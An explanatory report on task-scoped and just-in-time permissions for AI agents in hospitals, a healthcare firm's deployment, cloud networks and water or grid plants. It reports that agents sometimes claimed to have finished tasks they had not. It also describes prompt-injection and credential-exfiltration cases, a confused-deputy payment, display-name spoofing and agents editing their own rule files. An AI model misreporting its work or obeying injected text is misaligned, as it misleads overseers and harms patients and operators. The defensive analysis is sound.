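A later study, *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011), offers a way to reduce the number of accesses that need review. Fabbri and LeFevre looked for the reasons behind ordinary accesses to records at the University of Michigan Health System. For example, a patient's appointment with a doctor explains why the doctor opened the record. Using data already in the hospital's systems, they could explain more than 94% of accesses.

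The study suggests that a hospital could grant most permissions automatically, based on appointments, referrals and orders. Reviewers could then concentrate on the accesses that nothing in the system explains. But the study wasn't about emergency access, and an explanation doesn't prove that an access was proper, since a doctor with an appointment could still read unrelated notes. For an agent, the appointment would have to match its current task as well as the doctor it works for.

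### When refusing access harms the patient

Clinicians have a serious objection to just-in-time permissions. A patient may suffer if an agent has to wait for access or doesn't get it. American regulators evidently shared this concern when they exempted requests for records for treatment purposes from the minimum necessary standard.

Denying an agent access to a record can be more dangerous than denying a doctor access, because a doctor who cannot open a record knows they haven't seen it. Suppose an agent is listing a patient's medicines for the emergency department but cannot see psychiatric prescriptions. If the patient takes lithium for bipolar disorder, the agent may produce a list that looks complete but omits lithium. A doctor who trusts the list might prescribe ibuprofen, which can raise lithium to toxic levels.

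One app built on HealthClaw Guardrails fills in medical forms for patients but never infers "no known allergies" from an empty list. The patient has to confirm that there are none. A hospital agent should likewise report every refusal in its output, so that the doctor sees "psychiatric medicines not checked" instead of a list that looks complete.

An access policy can look sensible and still block legitimate work. Neupane and colleagues propose a system that decides each request using attributes of the user, the data, the action and the circumstances. In one example, a cardiologist may read heart data with a sensitivity of 2 or less between 8:00 and 18:00. That rule would deny access to a cardiologist on the night shift.

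The system also keeps a risk score for each session and ends the session if the score gets too high:

risk score = (sum of the sensitivity levels) × (number of accesses)

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 5, and the suggested limit for a cardiologist is 20. If a cardiologist opens three items of sensitivity 3, the score is (3 + 3 + 3) × 3 = 27, and the session ends. Because the formula multiplies total sensitivity by the number of accesses, the score grows quickly when a doctor needs to read many items.

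Neupane and colleagues tested the system on 200 simulated requests and report 99.1% accuracy, although no whole number of correct decisions out of 200 gives that percentage. The system also ended every session that exceeded its limit. These results indicate that the software follows its rules, but a test without real patients cannot show whether overly strict rules would harm them.

### Three ways to reduce the harm

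The first remedy is to prepare bundles of permissions for common tasks. A hospital could decide in advance that a discharge letter needs the patient's diagnoses, medicines, allergies and notes from the current stay. When a clinician treating the patient starts the letter, the agent gets the bundle automatically. The system by Neupane and colleagues took an average of 12.3 milliseconds to decide on a request, so a delay long enough to matter would more likely come from waiting for a person. Bundles also fit HIPAA, which lets hospitals use standard protocols for routine disclosures.

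A bundle for urgent care should give the agent broad read access to the current patient's record. The lithium example is a reason to include all medicines, even sensitive ones. This exposes more information if something goes wrong, so the hospital should be stricter about access to other patients' records and about sending data outside. It also needs to update the bundles as clinical practice changes.

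Another remedy is to grant the agent read access immediately but hold any changes for approval. In an emergency, a doctor mostly needs an agent for information, and reading doesn't change the patient's treatment or corrupt the record. *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT* gives the example of an agent that proposes an order that a person must still sign. If the order is urgent, the doctor can enter it directly.

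HealthClaw Guardrails enforces this order of events. When an agent tries to record a blood pressure reading, the program rejects the request until the agent has obtained a separate, short-lived credential for writing. It then holds the reading until a person confirms it. The confirmation is the weak point because, for clinical data, the program accepts a line in the request saying that a person has confirmed, and the agent's own software could add that line. Health Samurai acknowledges this. For real-world actions such as phone calls, the program uses a separate approval route with a single-use credential. Hospitals would be wise to demand the same for prescriptions.

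Some cases will fall outside every bundle, so an agent also needs an emergency route. It should give read-only access to one patient's record and close automatically after a short time. Someone should review each use within days, which is feasible only if the bundles cover enough cases to keep its use rare. If staff see the warning often, they will get used to it and click through, as they do with many clinical alerts.

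### Who should be able to open the emergency route

The safest person to grant emergency access is a clinician treating the patient, using their own login on a screen or device the agent does not control. The agent could request access and explain what it is missing, but it should never be able to grant itself access. Otherwise, a hidden claim in a referral letter that the patient is dying might be enough to make the agent open the record. For the same reason, a hospital shouldn't give an agent an emergency password to keep for later.

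IT administrators and the agent's vendor should not be able to open the emergency route either, because they aren't treating anyone and cannot judge whether the need is real. The log should name both the clinician and the agent, and the reviewer should be someone else, such as a member of the hospital's privacy office. In many emergencies, the clinician can read the record directly, which is probably faster and gives the agent no extra access.

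An agent working overnight may have no clinician watching it. If it comes across something urgent that it cannot read, it should alert the doctor on call, and then a second person if the doctor doesn't answer. If this is too slow for a particular task, the hospital should add the missing data to the bundle or leave the task to staff.

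## Nine agents at a healthcare company: a 90-day deployment

In March 2026, a healthcare technology company published an employee's account of nine AI agents the company runs in production. The agents can run commands, open files, query databases and exchange messages. The company handles patient data and treats every security flaw in the agents as a potential HIPAA violation.

The company lists the outside services that three types of agent may contact. Research and development agents connect to GitHub, where programmers store code, and Linear, where they track tasks. Operations agents send messages through Slack and Telegram. A security agent inspects the machines the other agents run on.

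The company sorts the dangers into six areas: exposed credentials, misuse of the ability to run commands, data leaving over the network, manipulated prompts, database access and configuration drift. In configuration drift, machines that should have the same security settings gradually diverge.

### Keys in plain files

The agents ran on nine virtual machines. On 3 February 2026, the company's machine image, the template for new machines, had no firewall and stored credentials in .bashrc, a file that Linux runs when someone opens a command line. Each key in that file becomes an environment variable, a value that other programs can read. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that programs started by an agent inherit these variables unless something removes them. A script that only counts words would therefore receive every key.

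The agents use OpenClaw, the program behind the gym booking. OpenClaw's documentation warns that an agent can read any key stored as plain text in its settings file, openclaw.json, or in the .env files where programmers often keep secrets. A hijacked agent can steal these keys simply by opening the file and sending its contents to the attacker.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise that tested almost exactly this in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent a prompt that looked like routine work. One step in the prompt was to read a file of Amazon cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the agent's user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect.

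The healthcare company replaced its machine image twice. The 16 February version added a firewall and made .env files readable only by their owner. The 9 March version added logs of outgoing connections and a filter on the internet addresses that machines could look up.

### What the audit found

On 11 March, the security agent, which the company calls Tony, found four high-severity problems on three of the nine machines.

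| Machine | Problem | Repair on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Galadriel | 12 keys in .bashrc | Removal of the keys from the file, with a backup |
| Galadriel | Settings file readable by every account on the machine | Access for the file's owner only |
| Boromir | Settings file readable by every account on the machine | Access for the file's owner only |
| Gandalf | Key to Amazon Bedrock, which runs language models, in .bashrc | Removal of the key from the file, with a backup |

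It is unclear how long the keys had been exposed. If the problems dated from the 3 February image, they had lasted 36 days. Four medium-severity findings, all about .env files on Gandalf and Boromir, were still open when the company published its account. The other six machines had no problems above low severity, but without a comparison group of unhardened machines, it is hard to tell how much the new images contributed.

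The repairs probably did less than the word "remediated" suggests. Restricting a file to its owner keeps out other accounts on the machine, but an agent normally runs under the account that owns its settings, so a hijacked agent could still read them. A backup of a file with 12 keys contains the same keys, and OpenClaw advises treating such copies as live secrets. The company's list of repairs doesn't include replacing the keys. Anyone who had already copied one could have kept using it.

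Tony searched settings, command histories and workspace files. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) identifies other places where this family of agents leaves secrets. The tool-call log stores them unredacted, and an agent may copy them into its long-term memory or into a document it emails to colleagues. Tony's search can therefore miss exposed keys on a machine.

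Still, the audit is useful evidence that keys in files are hard to keep track of, because it found at least 13 keys in start-up files after the company had issued two hardened images. The company describes the hardening as a 90-day process, but the before-and-after comparison covers only the 36 days between the first image and the audit.

### A service that holds the keys

The company addresses exposed keys with a credential proxy, a small service between an agent and external services. The agent sends the proxy a request without a key. The proxy adds the key, forwards the request and passes back the reply. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, uses the same method for its agent sandboxes. The agent sees only a placeholder, such as "proxy-managed", instead of the key.

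In the company's design, each agent runs in one container and its proxy in another. Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, gives the keys only to the proxy. The company says this eliminates the class of problem that Tony found. But the company describes the proxy both as implemented and as part of a system it was still moving to, and the latest machine image still used .env files. The March audit therefore can't be used to judge how well the proxy works.

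Two tests of similar systems are more informative. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a credential vault made by their employer, Corvic. They ran 16 checks from inside the agent's sandbox, searching environment variables and files for keys and calling websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and found no exposed key. One connection failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request, which stopped the agent from working but leaked nothing.

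Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built their own intermediary, *CapSeal*, and tried to make agents reveal a web service's key. Two systems that gave the agent the key leaked it in every trial, while CapSeal never did. Both tests were small and run by the designers, but the results are easy to believe because an agent can't reveal a key it never received.

A proxy changes where a key is stored but not how long it lasts. Kubernetes keeps a stored secret until someone changes or deletes it, so a key with no expiry date remains a static credential. The proxy does make keys easier to replace, because staff update one stored copy instead of searching nine machines. Anthropic goes further in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The user's credentials stay outside the agent's virtual machine, which receives a token with reduced permissions for one session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting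 the user's own access.

### What an agent can do without a key

Suppose a hospital's proxy holds a key that allows it to read and change every patient's chart. If a hidden instruction makes the agent handling Dr Osei's MRI request ask for a thousand other patients' notes, the proxy adds the key to those requests too, so the agent can do everything the key allows without ever seeing it.

This is another confused deputy problem, and it can involve several agents. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The first agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment is made with a valid credential.

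Kenney and colleagues gave each of eight threats a score out of 25, before and after adding a vault, based on their judgment rather than measurements. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

The intermediary also has to check what each request would do in order to limit the agent. In CapSeal, the agent first asks for permission to perform one kind of action, such as sending data in a fixed format to one address. The intermediary checks the request against a policy and can require further approval. It then issues a handle that works only in the current session, expires, and allows a set number of uses. An administrator can revoke the handle immediately.

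This would bring just-in-time, task-scoped access to a service that accepts only permanent keys. It would also add little delay, since CapSeal added a median of about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request. However, the trials by Jin and colleagues provide little evidence that the limits prevent misuse, because none of the systems performed an unauthorised action, including the two that gave the agent the key.

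GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes another approach. GitHub keeps secrets away from its agents but assumes that a hijacked agent could still flood a project with junk, so it holds an agent's proposed changes until the agent has finished running. Software then checks their type, number and content, and might allow at most three proposed code changes per run. For a hospital, the equivalent would be a limit of one insurance request per MRI task.

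*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) combines a similar check with the design the healthcare company chose. The servers that run an agent's tools hold the keys, and a separate policy blocks every action by default. The policy can limit an agent to particular tools, code repositories and parts of a Kubernetes system. These limits are set for each agent, so the design would need another rule to tie them to the agent's current task.

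Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns against relying on narrow permissions alone, because they depend on an assumption about what the model can't do with a narrow token, which may stop being true as models improve. Anthropic therefore keeps tokens out of reach of the code its agents write. But a proxy that uses the tokens for the agent raises the same concern, because a more capable model may also find more harmful uses for the requests the proxy accepts. A hospital needs both narrow permissions and tokens that the agent's code can't reach.

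### The other three layers

The credential proxy is one of four layers in the company's design. Another is gVisor, which stands between an agent's programs and the machine's operating system. If an agent runs a destructive command, gVisor should confine the damage to that agent's container. It doesn't limit what the agent can do to an outside service.

The network layer gives each type of agent a list of permitted destinations, and it blocks and logs traffic to any others. This stops an agent from sending data to an unknown server, but all three lists include Anthropic's service because the agents need it to reach their language model. An outside researcher reported a flaw of this kind in Claude Cowork. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's Anthropic key. The agent used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account, and the network filter allowed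 it because Anthropic's service was on the list.

Anthropic now treats each permitted destination as a "capability grant", because it gives access to every function there. Its fix was a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. The healthcare company would need a similar check for Anthropic's service, and probably for GitHub and Telegram, where an attacker can also open an account.

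The fourth layer is meant to protect the model from misleading text. The company's software attaches a trusted label to each message, giving the sender, channel and time, and marks outside content as untrusted. Five written rules require the agent to ignore instructions in such content and to ask the user when in doubt. The company calls this its most brittle layer because it works only if the model follows the rules.

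The layer is partly a response to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), in which twenty researchers probed OpenClaw agents for two weeks. In one case, someone took control of an agent by changing their display name to match its owner's. A trusted sender label should help against this attack. But OpenClaw agents can edit their own instruction files, including the one where the company put its five rules, so a hijacked agent could delete the rules unless the company locks the file.

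The company says its design directly addresses nine of the eleven cases that Shapira and colleagues describe. One of the nine is agents helping each other solve a technical problem, which the company says needs no defence, so eight is a fairer count. The company matched defences to descriptions of the attacks, which is weaker evidence than repeating the attacks. It compares the machine images with the planned system on seven controls, and none of them restricts database queries, although database access is one of the company's six risk areas.

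None of the four layers grants access for a task and withdraws it afterwards. The network lists come closest to a role ceiling, since they limit what each type of agent may reach. Agents sometimes need temporary access to a new destination, and the company says these exceptions are difficult to manage. The planned system also includes Temporal, software that tracks a job from start to finish. The company could use it to tell the proxy when a task has ended, which task-length credentials require.

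### An auditor with access to every machine

Tony has more standing access than any other agent in the account. It can log in to all nine machines and change cloud settings for audit logs. The company acknowledges that this access makes Tony the most valuable target. Tony's network list also includes Google's metadata service, which can issue cloud credentials to programs on a machine. Kenney and colleagues counted it as a success when an agent could not reach that service.

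The company limits Tony's cloud account and records its actions in Google's administrative logs, which Tony cannot alter. The logs cover changes to cloud resources but not each command Tony runs after logging in to a machine. If an attacker used Tony to read a file of keys, the logs might not show it.

Tony was also the main means of detecting problems, so nobody can estimate how many it missed. Shapira and colleagues found that agents sometimes reported completing tasks they hadn't completed, such as deleting confidential information that was still accessible. If Tony checked its own repairs, a person or a conventional program should repeat the check.

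Searching files for keys doesn't require a language model. The company suggests using conventional scanners in future, or separating the system that finds problems from the one that repairs them. The scanner could then have read-only access, and the repair system could get permission to change one file on one machine after a person approved the finding. In the March audit, the high-severity problems would have required four approvals.

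## Critical infrastructure: stricter approval for riskier operations

A person can manage four approvals for one audit, but agents that look after a large network can make hundreds of requests a day, so someone has to decide which ones need human approval. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets agents read fairly freely but makes changes harder to authorise the more damage they could do.

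The infrastructure in the title is a cloud provider's computer network, spread over hundreds of data centres. Malik and colleagues all work at Microsoft but don't name the provider. A mistake in such a network can cut off millions of users, but engineers can often fix it by restoring a device's saved settings. Restoring settings can't repair physical damage such as a burst water main, so the system's results apply only partly to power stations and water plants.

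### Five checks and a sixth

Each request carries a combined identity, made up of a token for the person who started the work, the agent's own identity, and details such as the incident that prompted the request. As with Dr Osei's agent, the permission covers only what the person, the agent's role and the circumstances all allow.

Suppose a router fails at a site called dc2-west, and an engineer asks an agent to find out why. The engineer's team has a role, adapted here from a sample in the paper, that covers sites whose names begin with dc1, dc2 or dc3. The agent asks TopologyService, a tool that holds a map of the network, for details of the router. The system makes these checks in order:

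1. **Combined identity.** The engineer's token is recent and the agent's identity is valid.
2. **Group membership.** The request comes from a member of the required security group.
3. **Tool.** The role includes TopologyService.
4. **Function.** The role includes GetDeviceInfo, the function that looks up a device.
5. **Parameter values.** The site's name begins with dc2, so it is on the list.

The agent gets its answer. If it then asks for the details of a router at dc7-west, the request passes the first four checks and fails the fifth. A request to change the dc2 router's settings would fail the fourth check because the role doesn't include the function for updating devices.

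A sixth check covers the circumstances of the request. For example, a rule might allow requests only during an open incident and for at most ten devices. Only this check ties permission to the current work, and it does so loosely, since diagnosing a router and restarting it can be part of the same incident.

Malik and colleagues consider the fifth check essential. An agent that could look up any device could map the entire network without using a forbidden function. But the check compares text, which is easy to get wrong. One sample rule blocks changes to any environment whose name starts with "prod-", so it would not block changes to one named "production-east". A list of permitted names is safer, because the system refuses any name the list's author forgot to include.

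*Securing AI Agents* (Ganie, 2025) proposes a simpler scheme for industry that checks the human user's role. This would stop an unauthorised person from using the agent. But if an authorised engineer asked the agent to read a maintenance log, an instruction hidden in the log could still make the agent do anything the engineer's role allows.

### Harder approval for changes

Malik and colleagues divide operations into three levels.

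| Authorization | How long it lasts | What it is for | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary role | Indefinitely | Reading and diagnosis | Read |
| Temporary elevation | Up to eight hours | Changes to settings | Act only through a playbook |
| Approval by several people | One operation | Changes to production systems | Nothing; it cannot start the request |

An ordinary role gives standing read access, although the check on circumstances can narrow it. Just-in-time permissions apply to changes.

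A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested in advance. If the agent concludes that a router needs a restart, it passes the job to a playbook that has permission to restart routers. The agent cannot add steps of its own, but it can still pick the wrong playbook or the wrong router. The playbook therefore has to check that the router belongs to the incident. Otherwise, it can become a confused deputy, using its own permission to restart the wrong router on the agent's behalf.

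The paper is inconsistent about how strict the read-only rule is. One table limits agents to reading, while another lets them write to monitoring, office and software development systems if each tool's rules permit it. The second table still bars agents from changing the core platform or network devices. Even people can connect directly to a device only through emergency access.

Agents may not request approval from several people. Malik and colleagues argue that software whose behaviour varies from one run to the next should never authorise its own high-risk operations, however good its record. This doesn't quite justify the rule, because the approvers could still refuse an agent's request.

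The rule makes more sense as protection for the approvers. If an attacker hid an instruction in an incident report, an agent that could start requests might send several busy people a harmful change with a persuasive explanation. Under the rule, one person has to be convinced by the explanation and request the change under their own name before anyone else sees it. The protection is weaker if that person just pastes in the agent's explanation, or if all the approvers tend to make the same mistakes.

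### Eight months in production

The system had been running for eight months and covered more than 20 agents, more than 60 playbooks and 123 human users. Its checks took an average of 3.2 milliseconds, and 99% finished within 8.1 milliseconds. The agents carried out about 450 operations a day, and the system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, which would be one or two a day.

It also detected and blocked 47 attempts to gain extra permissions. Malik and colleagues found that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their permitted set because the model had hallucinated abilities. A system that allowed everything not explicitly forbidden would have let some of those attempts through.

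Malik and colleagues report that no agent made an unauthorised change. This is encouraging, but it mainly shows that the checks worked as specified. The count would not include undetected failures or authorised changes that turned out to be mistakes. The playbooks ran 1,474 times, and Malik and colleagues don't report how often they were the wrong response.

In a companion paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026) reports that agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood kinds of incident without human help. They took unnecessary action in less than 5% of cases, and customers noticed none of these actions. Before each fix, the system estimates how many services and customers a failure could affect, and it refers the decision to a person if the estimate is too high. It also saves the old settings and restores them automatically if the fix doesn't work.

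The two papers are hard to reconcile. Malik describes an "execution agent" that applies fixes to the network, while the paper on access control leaves that to playbooks, though the execution agent may only start playbooks. They also differ on whether an agent can earn trust. In the companion paper, an agent with a good record can progress from suggesting fixes to applying them alone, and too many failures move it back. At the highest level, it can revise its own procedures. But playbooks are trusted because people reviewed them, which no longer holds if an agent can rewrite them.

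The combined identity requires the engineer to have an active session, so an agent that finds a fault at 03:00 may have to wait for someone to log in. A permanent account for the agent would avoid the wait but bring back standing access.

### What the agencies allow near physical equipment

Guidance for physical plants is more restrictive. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a voluntary guide by nine agencies from seven countries, says organisations almost certainly should not let language models make safety decisions. "Safety" here means preventing physical harm to people and property. An agent might summarise a boiler's maintenance history, but it shouldn't decide whether the boiler is safe to restart. The agencies mainly worry that the models are unreliable and can invent plausible data.

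The agencies say language models typically belong on a company's business network, where they might work with data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machines. A predictive model might flag a generator as likely to fail within 30 days, and the maintenance team would then decide what to do.

CISA and its partners also want organisations to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They say that, besides approving actions, operators should learn to check the AI's output against another source, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. Operators should also keep up their manual skills, which may fade if the AI does most of the work. The organisation should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant goes back to conventional automation.

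The agencies prefer that plants push data out to the AI rather than give it a permanent connection into the plant. This could remove much of the access problem, because an agent that reads an exported copy needs no credential for the control system. Only its proposed changes have to go back in, and the plant can check those one at a time.

### Old controllers, lost connections and fast loops

Even those few changes are hard to check because many controllers cannot verify permission. Modbus, an industrial protocol from 1979, is still common. In its basic form, a command to change a value contains little more than a device number, a command code, a memory address and the new value. The message has no field for a token, and the controller executes any valid command that reaches it.

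Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than twenty years, according to CISA guidance quoted by MeriTalk. CISA interviewed plant owners and operators to find out why so few use them, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* lists cost and fear of interrupting the plant among the obstacles.

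That fear is reasonable. Industrial equipment can stay in service for decades and often runs without a break, so operators have few chances to update it. Even scanning some older systems for weaknesses could cause a stoppage. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) therefore rejects applying office security methods wholesale to industrial plants. Zero trust means checking each request on its merits instead of trusting everything already inside the network, and just-in-time access is based on the same idea.

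Plants also have to keep running when their outside connections are down. Operators sometimes cut a connection on purpose, for example during a cyberattack, and GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity for Operational Technology Networks* reports that joint guidance on connecting to these systems includes planning for isolation. If the policy decision point is in a distant data centre, nobody can grant or revoke permissions while the plant is disconnected. Refusing the agent's new requests should be harmless if the plant can run without the agent, but the plant still needs a local way to end changes already in effect.

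Control loops also run too fast for people to approve each adjustment. If a controller adjusts a valve ten times a second, it makes 600 adjustments in the minute an operator might take to read one request. Automatic checks can cause delays too, and the Cloud Security Alliance warns that late signals could affect physical safety. It is sensible to let the controller make the adjustments and have people approve only its target, called the setpoint.

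### A gateway in front of the controller

An old controller that can't check a signed token can be placed behind a gateway, a small computer that all network traffic to the controller passes through. The gateway receives each request with its token and checks the signature, expiry time, device, command and value. If all are valid, it sends the controller an ordinary Modbus command. When the grant expires, the gateway stops forwarding commands. None of this requires modifying the controller.

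Such products are already on sale. Xage Security's *Navigating the New 2026 US Government Interagency Guidance* advertises just-in-time access for older controllers, though this is the company's marketing rather than a test result.

The gateway, like the healthcare company's credential proxy, has standing access of its own, so anyone who takes it over can send the controller whatever they like.

A gateway also can't detect anything that bypasses it. Help Net Security notes that it doesn't protect communications beyond the part of the network it covers. A technician might plug a laptop straight into the controller or turn a dial on the front panel. After sending a command to open a valve, the gateway can't detect whether the valve stuck unless it can read a separate sensor. It may also approve two commands that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as closing the valves on both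 sides of a running pump.

### Access rules for the North American grid

Electricity companies in North America must follow rules on who can reach their control systems. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these rules as Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's *CIP-004-7* covers granting and revoking access to systems that could have a high or medium impact on the grid. Its deadlines are far longer than the lifetime of a temporary token like the one in the MRI example.

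| Event | CIP-004-7 | Ten-minute token for one task |
|---|---|---|
| Granting access | The company authorises a person based on need | The server authorises one task |
| Confirming that the holder has authorization | Every calendar quarter | At each request |
| Confirming that the permissions are still necessary | At least every 15 months | When the agent requests a new token |
| Ending access | Remote access ends within 24 hours of a dismissal | Access ends within ten minutes |
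| Change of job | Unneeded access ends by the day after the company decides it is unnecessary | The next task needs a new token |

The NERC deadlines are maximums, so a company can also use temporary tokens. But if tokens last ten minutes, almost none would be active at a quarterly review, so it would make more sense to review the maximum permissions for each role and the rules for issuing tokens.

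NERC wrote the standard for people. Before getting access, a person must complete training, an identity check, and a seven-year criminal history check. These requirements don't make sense for an agent. A company could vet the employees who control the agent, but it is unclear whether an auditor would accept that. A commentator on Energy Central points out that the CIP standards neither allow nor forbid AI, since NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI became important.

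Regulators have worried about software connecting to software for at least a decade. Alrich (2016) quotes a FERC warning that a machine could communicate remotely with a grid control system "without any access credentials" where the rules for human users did not apply. A later standard, CIP-005-7, requires companies to be able to detect and cut off vendors' remote sessions, including those between machines. This would help stop a vendor's runaway agent, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do before someone notices.

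In March 2026, FERC approved eleven revised standards, which take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) explains that the standards recognise policy enforcement points, which are components, such as gateways, that carry out access decisions. This recognition should make gateways easier to fit into a compliance programme, but it does not require limiting access to a task.

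Many systems fall outside these access rules. NERC (2026) found that most of the operational technology that keeps the grid running is now outside the high- and medium-impact categories. For low-impact systems, FERC (2026) has approved a separate standard that adds identity checks for remote users. A company that connected an agent to a small solar farm might therefore have to verify who is connecting but not have to meet the deadlines in the table.

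### A pressure change at a water plant

The CIP standards don't apply to water plants, so the plant in this invented example sets its own rules. An old controller at a pumping station adjusts the pumps many times a second to hold the water pressure in a district's pipes at a setpoint of 5.0 bar. An agent on the company's business network reads exported data and notices that the district uses little water at night but loses a lot through leaks. It proposes reducing the pressure to 4.6 bar between 01:00 and 04:00.

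The plant's engineers have already set limits, which the agent cannot change.

| Limit | Engineers' rule | The agent's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Between 4.4 and 5.2 bar | 4.6 bar |
| Duration | At most four hours, including the return | Three hours |
| Rate of change | At most 0.02 bar a minute | 0.02 bar a minute, so 20 minutes each way |

The rate matters because a sudden change in pressure can send a shock wave through the pipes and burst one. The limit on value is a fixed range because, if only the size of each change were limited, the agent could bring the pressure down to 3.8 bar with three cuts of 0.4 bar.

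The policy decision point automatically refuses any proposal outside the limits. If a hidden instruction made the agent ask for 2 bar, the operator would never have to consider the request. This proposal is within the limits, so it goes to Mr Haddad, the operator on duty, on a console the agent doesn't control. He sees the current and proposed settings, the times and the data behind the request. Before approving the change, he compares the station's reading with a separate gauge on the highest street in the district, where the pressure is lowest, and checks that no repairs are planned.

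The gateway carries out the change by following a fixed program, much like a playbook, and the agent never connects to the controller. Starting at 01:00, the gateway lowers the setpoint by 0.02 bar every minute until it reaches 4.6 bar at 01:20. At 03:40 the gateway begins to raise the setpoint, which is back at 5.0 bar by 04:00.

Mr Haddad's approval has to cover restoring the pressure as well as reducing it, because the effect of a command can outlast the permission to send it. If the plant had only given the agent a token that expired at 04:00, the agent would have lost its permission on time, but the controller would have stayed at 4.6 bar until someone noticed.

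Mr Haddad can cancel at any time. If he cancels at 01:10, when the setpoint is 4.8 bar, the gateway takes ten minutes to bring it back, because an instant return would break the limit on the rate of change. If the plant loses its outside connection at 02:00, the gateway still has the grant and a clock, so it returns the setpoint as planned.

If the gateway fails, the controller will hold the last setpoint it received. A newer controller might have its own timer, but at this station someone has to respond to an alarm and reset the controller by hand. The engineers should therefore permit only setpoints that the plant could safely hold for much longer than four hours.

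Sometimes the automatic return would be a mistake. If a main cracks at 03:00, the repair crew may want the pressure to stay low, so Mr Haddad needs to be able to stop the return and take over the setpoint under his own login. The station also has a standby pump that starts if the pressure drops below 4.2 bar. Neither the agent nor the gateway can change that threshold, because it is a safety setting.

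An operator can easily handle one approval a night. If the agent requested a pressure change every ten minutes, Mr Haddad and his colleagues would receive 144 requests a day, probably too many to read carefully. The company should also ask whether it needs an agent for this job. CISA and its partners advise considering established technology first, and an ordinary timer could lower the pressure at one o'clock every morning.

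## An experiment in deriving permissions from the task description

The engineers at the pumping station could set limits in advance because their agent had one job. An agent in an office or a clinic may get a different request every few minutes, so someone or something has to decide which permissions each request needs. Giving tokens a short lifetime doesn't remove the need for that decision, because a token that opens every record is too broad even if it expires in ten minutes.

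*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to summarise the open issues in one repository. The agent needs two read-only tools, and a token limited to reading that repository would have prevented an attack. But the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write code, and the one after that may involve another repository.

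Tests of task-scoped access can skip the problem of working out which permissions a task needs. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested whether a server enforced lists of permitted actions and data that the researchers had written for each task. The server passed all eight tests of key-bound tokens, including one with a stolen token, but a clinic has no researcher to write such a list for every request.

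Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software could write the list by reading the request.

### Three layers that must agree

Noyan's system grants a permission only if three layers allow it. The first is the role ceiling, a fixed list of permissions for each department. The second is the classifier, a small language model that reads the task description and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. A permission passes this layer if its estimate is above a threshold, which is higher for riskier permissions. The third is a set of forbidden combinations, which removes one permission from any dangerous pair, such as reading the company database and contacting outside web addresses.

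The agent doesn't declare what it needs and can't communicate with the classifier, so a hijacked agent can't invent a justification. Noyan argues that this protection should hold as agents become more capable, because an agent can't misuse a credential it never received.

The test data came from an earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026). Noyan invented a software company with six departments and had a language model write 600 requests that its staff might make, without showing the model the list of 15 permissions. In a separate step, a model labelled each request with the fewest permissions it needed.

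Noyan then labelled 60 of the requests by hand and compared the labels with the model's results. Of the 20 disagreements, Noyan attributed 10 to human error and 8 to the model, and considered 2 ambiguous. So even an expert with the company's policy to hand can misjudge what a task needs. Noyan did all the labelling and settled the disagreements alone, so the labels may contain undetected errors.

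The role ceilings needed correcting too. In the first version, the labels included 46 permissions that the departments' ceilings didn't allow. Engineers, for example, could not read email, although they routinely received it from outside the company. Noyan widened some ceilings, clarified the policy and generated new requests, after which three such cases remained. A hospital could use the same method to find gaps in its roles before its staff run into them.

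### Measuring excess permission

Noyan sorted the permissions into three tiers. Four high-risk permissions have a weight of 3, eight medium-risk ones a weight of 2, and three low-risk ones a weight of 1. An agent that holds everything therefore has a total weight of

(4 × 3) + (8 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 31

Suppose an employee in the finance department uploads a list of invoices and asks for a downloadable summary. The agent has to read the uploaded file (weight 1) and export a new one (weight 2). If the classifier also lets it read the company database (weight 3), the weighted excess is 3. The agent's permissions have a total weight of 6, so the system has removed 25 of the 31 points of exposure, or 80.6%.

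| Permissions granted | Total weight | Weighted excess | Exposure removed | Can the agent finish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 31 | 28 | 0% | Yes |
| Read upload, export file, read database | 6 | 3 | 80.6% | Yes |
| Read upload, export file | 3 | 0 | 90.3% | Yes |
| Read upload only | 1 | 0 | 96.8% | No |
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | No |

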